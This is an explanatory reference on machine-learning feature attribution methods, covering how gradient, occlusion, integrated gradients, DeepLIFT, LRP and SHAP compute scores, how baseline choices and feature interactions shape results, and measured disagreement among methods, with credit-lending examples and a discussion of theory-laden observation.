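# Feature attribution: why methods disagree, what the baseline assumes, and whether the scores are neutral observations

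## What is an attribution score, and what would make one a neutral observation?

Feature attribution methods explain an individual output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph or a field on a loan form, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers first scored inputs this way and later extended the idea to the internal parts of neural networks. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the two practices differ mainly in what they score, since both work by perturbing something, taking a gradient or fitting a simple linear model.

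Attribution scores are popular and contested. Widely used methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Many scores depend on a reference input that the researcher picks. Some methods produce pictures that barely change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers.

### Inputs, outputs and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and returns one or more scores. For an image classifier, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network multiplies these by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, repeats this over many layers, and ends with one score for each class, such as "wolf" or "husky". A loan model has the same form on a smaller scale. It might take fourteen fields, such as income, existing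 debt and length of credit history, and estimate the probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. Many credit models are collections of decision trees, not neural networks, but most of what follows applies to both.

Having the whole function in hand does not tell anyone why it gave this output for this input. The simplest tool for that question is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly and the others stay put:

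$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + h, \dots, x_d) - f(x_1, \dots, x_d)}{h}$$

Here $f$ is the output, $x_i$ is the feature in question, $d$ is the number of features and $h$ is the small change. If another 100 dollars of income lowers the estimated probability of default by 0.0002, the gradient for income is about −0.000002 per dollar. For a neural network, one calculation backward from the output gives the gradients for all 150,528 inputs, whereas changing the inputs one at a time would take a separate run for each. A tree model's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the analyst has to change the inputs directly.

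A saliency map is a picture of the attribution scores for an image's pixels. In the oldest version, each pixel's brightness is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A good map for this classifier would be bright over the snow and dark over the animal.

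Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge whether an attribution map is good, because there are as many unknown scores as there are features and only one prediction to constrain them. If fourteen scores only have to add up to the model's output, infinitely many sets of scores will do. Extra conditions rule some of these out, and different methods impose different conditions.

### Compared with what?

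A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the estimated risk of default falls as income rises to 60,000 dollars and is flat above that. For an applicant who earns 80,000 dollars, the gradient for income is zero because one more dollar makes no difference. Yet income is a large part of why the estimate is low. Measuring its contribution requires comparing this applicant with someone who earns less, and that person has to be chosen.

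That reference is the baseline, the input or distribution of inputs that represents a feature's absence. A photograph cannot have a missing pixel, so a removed pixel has to be replaced with some value, such as black or grey. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes how researchers should report such scores and works through two examples. The baseline is a heavily blurred copy of the input photograph for an image classifier, and a sample of 1,000 training records for a credit model.

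Another possible baseline for a credit model is the set of applicants it would approve. The procedure in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) starts with an approved applicant's form, swaps in the refused applicant's values one block of related fields at a time, and records how much the score changes with each swap. Because the order of the swaps affects these changes, the procedure averages over orders, and then over many approved applicants. The block with the largest average is the leading candidate for the reason for refusal.

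The choice between these two credit baselines can change the scores. Someone whose debts are ordinary for the whole pool, but higher than those of people who passed, could get a small score for debt against the first baseline and a large one against the second. Both scores are correct, but they measure different comparisons, and an unlabelled bar chart of "feature importance" does not show which one was used. Swapping can also produce a form that describes nobody, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The credit procedure keeps each block whole but does not check whether combinations of blocks are plausible. A model's output on an input unlike anything in its training data (an off-distribution input) may be poor evidence of how it treats real applicants.

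### Scores for the parts inside

A component is an internal part of a network, such as a single neuron or, in a language model, an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. The numbers a component produces on a given input are its activation. Component attribution gives each component a score, just as feature attribution gives each pixel a score. Researchers use these scores to pick out a circuit, a set of components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour.

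Researchers can read information from activations, for instance by training a small classifier to predict from them whether the text is about France. But an activation can contain information that the network never uses, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) bases its argument on this possibility. To test whether an activation affects the output, researchers change it. For example, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. Then they run it on "The capital of Poland is", but overwrite one attention head's activation with the value saved from the first run. If the probability of "Paris" jumps, that head carried something that matters to the answer.

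Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model, so many researchers instead use attribution patching, which estimates the results of those runs from gradients.

### Scores as evidence

People usually compute attribution scores to draw conclusions about a model. They take high scores on snow as evidence that a classifier relies on snow, and a large patching effect as evidence that a particular head drives a behaviour.

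US law requires lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. It also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, which the circular only interpreted. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose the reasons automatically. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it, the method groups related features into factors, scores each factor against a baseline and sends the applicant the factors with the largest contributions.

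*CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, presents its attribution scores as evidence about the model and not as causal claims about borrowers. That limit is sensible, but it still treats the scores as evidence about the model, which is the claim at issue here. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that in this field, as in other sciences, "measurements are not neutral", and they cite saliency maps and activation patching as cases where the choice of measurement affects the result.

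### Theory-ladenness

Philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether any observation is neutral. An observation is theory-laden when producing or interpreting it depends on assumptions that people might have expected it to test. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist cannot adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without relying on the theory of how that instrument works. He concluded that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. For example, Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which contradicted the prediction drawn from Newton's account of light as a stream of particles. But that prediction also rested on further assumptions about how matter acts on the particles, and the experiment could not show which assumption was wrong.

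Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, argued that seeing itself depends on theory. He imagines Tycho Brahe, who held that the sun moves round a fixed earth, and Kepler, who held the reverse, watching the same dawn. Tycho sees the sun rise and Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it, although their drawings of the scene might be identical. Thomas Kuhn applied this idea to the history of science in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He noted that a student looking at a photograph of particle tracks sees broken lines where a physicist sees familiar subatomic events. Expectation can even make people misreport what they are shown. When experimenters briefly showed people playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a black four of hearts, the viewers reported normal cards. But Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*,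 reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded that theory shapes perception strongly only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or the judgement is difficult. A theory is unlikely to make someone misread a needle on a clear dial. Reading an attribution score is more like reading the dial, at least until someone turns the scores into a heatmap and interprets the bright region, so the assumptions that matter most for attribution are probably those used to produce the number.

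If every observation depends on some theory, the dependence cannot be a fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain beliefs about thermometers are true. This is fine when nobody disputes those beliefs, but the same thermometer would be a poor way to find out whether mercury expands when heated. Even assuming the theory under test can be harmless. Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge drew on the idea that charge comes in fixed units, but they could still have contradicted it. The problem arises when the assumption guarantees the result. According to Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, an observation can avoid this circularity if the theories that support it are independent of the theory it tests. On this view,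 a neutral observation is one whose assumptions do not favour either side of the dispute it should settle, so two people who disagree about a network can both accept it.

### Three working requirements

Checking this for attribution scores requires more specific criteria. The three below are this reference's own and are not an accepted standard.

A neutral attribution score would not depend on which accepted method produced it. On one set of loan data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared two popular methods, SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. Eight of the top ten features were the same under both, but the feature that LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Anyone who cites home ownership as the model's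 main consideration is therefore partly reporting their choice of method. The two methods may measure different things, as a ruler and a scale do, but this is a good defence only if the researcher can say what each one measures and why the dispute calls for that quantity. Agreement between methods would not prove the scores correct either, since many researchers can agree on something false. Brewer and Lambert recount that about a hundred scientists published over 300 papers on the properties of N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist.

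A researcher should also be able to obtain the score without assuming the point in dispute. Suppose researchers disagree about whether a model weighs income heavily, and all the approved applicants in the baseline earn exactly what the refused applicant earns. Swapping one income for the other changes nothing, so income gets a score of zero however much weight the model puts on it. The choice of baseline determined this score before the model ran, even though nobody falsified anything. Real cases will be less obvious, and the person who picked the baseline may not know that it favors one answer.

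Last, the score should change when the network changes in a relevant way. Physicists used a similar test in the 1920s. Hans Pettersson's assistants had reported faint flashes on a screen, supposedly from particles that certain elements gave off under bombardment, while Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none from the same elements. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal running with a setting in which no particles could reach the screen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, and both sides stopped trusting the data. The equivalent for a network is to randomize its weights and compute the attribution again. If the scores stay the same, they did not reflect anything the network had learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes this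 check in its credit example and reports a similarity below 0.1 between the scores for the trained model and those for a randomized one, on a measure where 1 means the same pattern.

Which changes count as relevant under that requirement depends on whether the claim is about the network's behaviour or about the parts that produce it. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal wiring. Their scores for input features should then be identical, a condition that Wang and colleagues list as implementation invariance, but their scores for attention heads can legitimately differ.

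## How do the main methods compute their scores?

Let $f$ be one output of a model, such as an image classifier's score for "husky", $x$ the input to explain, $x_i$ one of its $d$ features, and $x'$ a baseline. Attribution methods use these to compute a score for each feature or image region. They differ in where they evaluate the model and how they combine the results.

### Gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

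A linear model hardly needs an attribution method. If the score for "husky" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight shows how strongly the output responds to that pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this reasoning to deep networks. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $x^0$ a linear function approximates it:

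$$f(x) \approx f(x^0) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^0)\,(x_i - x_i^0)$$

The gradients take the place of the weights, and their absolute values form the saliency map described earlier. A pixel scores high if a small change to it would change the output a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on object positions, while their network had seen only class labels. The result suggests that gradients contain information about where the object is. It is weaker evidence about what the classifier relied on, because a perfect map of the wolf-and-husky classifier would have highlighted the snow and failed the test.

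A gradient is a rate, and a rate alone does not show how much a feature contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it in the second investment. But suppose someone has put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. Multiplying each gradient by the input recovers these amounts:

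$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input, for a nonlinear model, as a first-order estimate of how far the output would change if the feature went to zero. The method therefore has a baseline of zero, even when none is stated. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if black has the value 0, every black pixel gets a score of 0, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. Multiplying by the input also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph and not from the network.

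Plain gradient maps usually look grainy, and Smilkov and colleagues suggested a reason. Most image networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of such a network consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient can jump wherever two pieces meet. The researchers moved a photograph a tiny distance in a random direction, too little for a person to notice and without changing the predicted class, and the gradient for one pixel swung widely along the way. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

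$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best maps, judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare with. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that the scattered bright pixels might accurately show what the network uses, in which case smoothing hides real information about the network.

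### Occlusion

It is also possible to remove a feature and run the model again. The score is the fall in the output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

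Occlusion scores are easy to interpret because each one is the difference between two actual outputs. The method is slow because every position needs its own run. The results also depend on the size of the square. When Ancona and colleagues repeated the procedure with different sizes, only the larger squares singled out the main subject. A small square leaves plenty of other evidence for the same class, so the output barely changes.

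### Saturation

The zero gradient for the applicant who earns 80,000 dollars is an example of saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes in a feature that has already changed it a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so it assigns no credit to the model's only feature, even though that feature completely determines the output.

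With two features, saturation can reverse a ranking. Take example A:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2 \quad \text{at } x = (2, 1)$$

The output is 1.5, of which 1 comes from $x_1$ and 0.5 from $x_2$. Because $x_1$ is already past the point where its effect stops growing, the gradient is $(0, 0.5)$. Multiplying by the input gives $(2 \times 0,\ 1 \times 0.5) = (0, 0.5)$, so both methods make $x_1$ look irrelevant. SmoothGrad gives nearly the same result. If the features range from 0 to 2, noise of 20% has a standard deviation of 0.4, and $x_1$ falls below 1, where its gradient is not zero, in fewer than 1% of the noisy copies. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives $(1, 0.5)$, which ranks $x_1$ first.

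### Integrated gradients

Occlusion avoids the flat region by taking one large step, at the cost of a run for every feature. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids it by collecting gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

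As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, the image starts out black and gradually brightens. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and multiplying it by $x_i - x'_i$ converts that average rate into an amount of change in the output.

In example A with baseline $(0, 0)$, the line passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is 1 while $2\alpha < 1$ and 0 afterwards, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the score of $x_1$ is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The gradient for $x_2$ is 0.5 throughout, so the score of $x_2$ is 0.5. IG therefore ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, the reverse of the gradient's ranking.

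These scores add up to 1.5, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. They always do, and this property is completeness. To see why, let $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which $h$ changes is the sum of every feature's gradient times that feature's speed along the line, which is $x_i - x'_i$. Adding up the changes from start to finish gives

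$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)(x_i - x'_i)\, d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

The first step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the last only swaps the order of the sum and the integral. The derivation still holds for a ReLU network as long as the line crosses the network's kinks at isolated points.

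Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they chose the method by writing down conditions that any attribution should meet. They treat two conditions as fundamental.

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a score other than zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: as noted earlier, networks that compute the same function must get the same scores.

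The gradient fails sensitivity, as the one-input example showed. IG meets it because of completeness, which requires that when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature receives the whole change in the output. IG also meets implementation invariance because its formula uses only the function's gradients, which do not depend on how a network computes the function.

Any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy all of the conditions, and different paths give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives two features equal scores when swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline. The conditions also leave the choice of baseline open. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black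 image because it contains no objects and the output for it is near zero.

In practice, integrated gradients approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so if they do not, the sum needs more gradient calculations.

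A linear model is another useful check. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere on the line, its average is $w_i$, and so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i$$

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) has a stray factor of $\alpha$ inside its integral, which halves this value. The halved scores would add up to half of $f(x) - f(x')$, violating completeness.

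### Rules for passing scores back through the layers

Several methods change the backward pass itself. In an ordinary gradient calculation, a signal travels from the output towards the input, and each ReLU passes it on if the ReLU's own input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Zeiler and Fergus had used a different rule in their "deconvnet", which they built to show what pattern excites a given neuron: a ReLU passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires both. If $z$ is the ReLU's input and $R$ is the signal arriving from above, the ReLU passes down

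$$R \ \text{ if } z > 0 \text{ and } R > 0, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Guided backpropagation was designed to give sharper pictures of what higher layers respond to, and it does. But its result is not the gradient of any function, as Springenberg and colleagues note. It also cannot show evidence against a class. For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ but guided backpropagation gives $(1, 0)$, so $x_2$ looks irrelevant even though it lowers the output.

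Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images when researchers devised these methods, build up *feature maps*, grids of activations that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps of the last convolutional layer, which they expect to respond to parts of objects while still keeping track of position. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Each map gets a weight, its average gradient, and the picture is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero:

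$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For the networks in the paper, $L$ was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide. The formula does not guarantee that the 196 values add up to the output. Grad-CAM's maps do depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Its maps closely resembled occlusion maps and took far less computing. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied Grad-CAM's maps by those from guided backpropagation to get both fine detail and class dependence, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

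Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass down shares of the output. LRP starts with the output's value and splits each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If neuron $i$ with activation $x_i$ feeds neuron $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, and $b_j$ is neuron $j$'s bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its inputs), the share of neuron $i$ is

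$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j}\, R_j$$

This is the basic rule, LRP-0. The common variant ε-LRP adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value near zero. DeepLIFT splits $f(x) - f(x')$ instead of $f(x)$, in proportion to how far each neuron's contribution moved from its baseline value. As *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains, this means a feature can receive credit even where the gradient is zero. In example A, with the saturating term built as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$ and a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives $(1, 0.5)$, as IG does.

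DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but it gives up implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ have the same output for every input. At $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ that output is 1, and IG gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$. DeepLIFT's scores differ because it takes an average slope at each ReLU separately and multiplies the averages, and a product of averages does not generally equal the average of the product. For someone who wants to know how the model behaves, the gap between 1.5 and 2 is an artefact of how the networks are built.

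### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Applied to a model, it works like the credit procedure described earlier, with single features in place of blocks: switch the features from their baseline values to the input's one at a time, and average each feature's effect over every possible order. The result for feature $i$ is

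$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that have already switched, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The scores satisfy completeness because the changes in every order add up to the total change in the model's output.

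Everything then depends on what "present" means. In the simplest version, baseline Shapley, the absent features take their baseline values:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\ x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP with an average in place of a fixed baseline, namely the output to expect given only the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

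That expectation is hard to compute, so their general-purpose methods approximate it by treating the features as independent and filling in absent ones with values from other records. When features are correlated, the approximation differs from the exact expectation. Suppose a model uses only income, and rent in the data always moves in step with income. The exact expectation gives income and rent equal scores, because knowing either one determines the output, while the approximation gives rent a score of zero.

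Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output and give nothing to missing features. They must also be consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its score does not fall. This uniqueness theorem is often the argument for preferring SHAP, but it applies only once someone has decided how to represent an absent feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares several ways of doing so, each of which produces its own scores.

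The same work clarifies how SHAP relates to LIME. Both can be put as a regression. Switch features on and off at random, run the model on each resulting input, and fit a linear function of the on-off pattern $z$, giving each pattern a weight $\pi(z)$. LIME sets the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee show that the regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and if

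$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features switched on. For a form with fourteen fields, a pattern with one field on gets about 900 times the weight of a pattern with seven. LIME's weights generally do not have this shape, so LIME and SHAP can rank features differently even when they query the model on the same inputs.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating $v$ for every set of features. Fourteen features give 16,384 sets, which is manageable, but twenty give over a million, and a photograph has too many pixels to do this without sampling. For tree models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly without evaluating every set. This helps explain SHAP's popularity in credit scoring.

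### When features interact

In example A, the methods that compare the input with a baseline all agree. IG, occlusion, DeepLIFT and baseline Shapley give $(1, 0.5)$, because each feature has its own separate effect on the output and there is only one way to divide the total. A shared baseline is no longer enough when the effect of one feature depends on another. Take example B, which Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare IG with the Shapley value:

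$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{at } x = (1, 3), \text{ with baseline } (0, 0)$$

A lender might work this way if it offers either the amount that the applicant's income supports (100,000 dollars) or the amount that the collateral supports (300,000 dollars), whichever is smaller. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.

IG follows the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Income is the smaller of the two along this path, so only its gradient is nonzero, and the scores are $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can switch. The output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the second feature to switch gets the whole change, and the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input. The loan drops to 0 without either feature, so the scores are $(1, 1)$, which add up to 2 even though the output changed by only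 1.

| Method | Example A: $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5x_2$ at (2, 1) | Example B: $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Baseline Shapley | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Change in output from (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |

None of the scores for example B is a mistake. IG suits an applicant who wants a bigger loan, since only more income would help. Occlusion is useful to someone who wants to know whether the lender could do without the collateral. The Shapley value suits someone who thinks two indispensable features deserve equal credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were promoting IG, wrote that preferring one result over the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

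### Which methods coincide, and when

For a linear model, Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give $x_i w_i$ with a zero baseline. If the baseline is the feature's average, IG and SHAP (under independence) both give $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. The plain gradient instead gives $w_i$ for every input.

For nonlinear models, Ancona and colleagues ask whether the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero together. Occlusion meets this condition by construction for $n = 1$, and IG meets it when $n$ is the total number of features. No method in their comparison meets it for all $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture interactions. They then measured how close each method came by removing a hundred random sets of features of each size from a thousand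 inputs per dataset. Occlusion best predicted the effect of removing a few features but got steadily worse as the sets grew. IG and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features and usually agreed closely. On a shallow sentiment classifier, which treated each word almost independently of its context, all the methods gave nearly the same scores.

Some methods agree even in networks that are far from linear. Ancona and colleagues also prove that gradient times input, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline are the same calculation in a network whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU and whose neurons have no biases. IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores in such a network. Without biases, scaling the input by a positive number scales every activation by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the input. The gradient is therefore constant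 along that line, and its average equals its value at the input. Example B is such a network, since $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and all four methods give $(1, 0)$ for it.

Biases can make these four methods disagree. The saturating term in example A needs a bias, and there gradient times input and LRP-0 give $x_1$ a score of 0, while IG and DeepLIFT give it 1. When the four agree on a network with few or small biases, that is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because the arithmetic would have made them agree anyway.

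## How much do the methods disagree, and why?

Most models in use are nonlinear and have bias terms, so attribution methods need not agree on them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much popular methods disagree in practice. They first asked people who use these methods what they would count as a disagreement.

### What counts as a disagreement

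The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States who used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results disagree. They mostly judged disagreement by which features ranked highest (usually the first five to ten), in what order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down, rather than by the values of the scores. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. One participant described a loan refusal for which one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another as a reason to lend.

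Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. To see how they work, suppose two methods score four fields of a loan form:

| | Income | Debt | Credit history | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 5 | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| Method 2 | 4 | −6 | −2 | 1 |

Four of the measures look only at each method's top $k$ features, ranked by size regardless of sign. The other two compare the rankings over any set of features that the user picks. With $k = 3$, and all four fields for the last two measures, the results are:

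| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both methods include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
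| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both put in the same order | 5/6 |

Two explanations can agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another, so a claim that two methods "mostly agree" means little without a stated measure.

### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses the weighted regression described earlier), gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad. They used two tables of data, along with news articles and photographs. One table came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and has seven features, such as age, race and number of prior offences. The other, German Credit, has more. The models included logistic regression, tree ensembles and several kinds of neural network. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers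 either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used many more than usually recommended, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

On the COMPAS neural network, gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and IG, but methods from different groups disagreed. This fits the formulas, since gradient and SmoothGrad give rates, while gradient times input and IG give amounts. For 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings correlated negatively for some defendants, a sharper conflict that the averages hid.

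Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, perhaps because more features allow more possible orders. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time. The two groups of methods from the COMPAS data were also less distinct here, since gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words.

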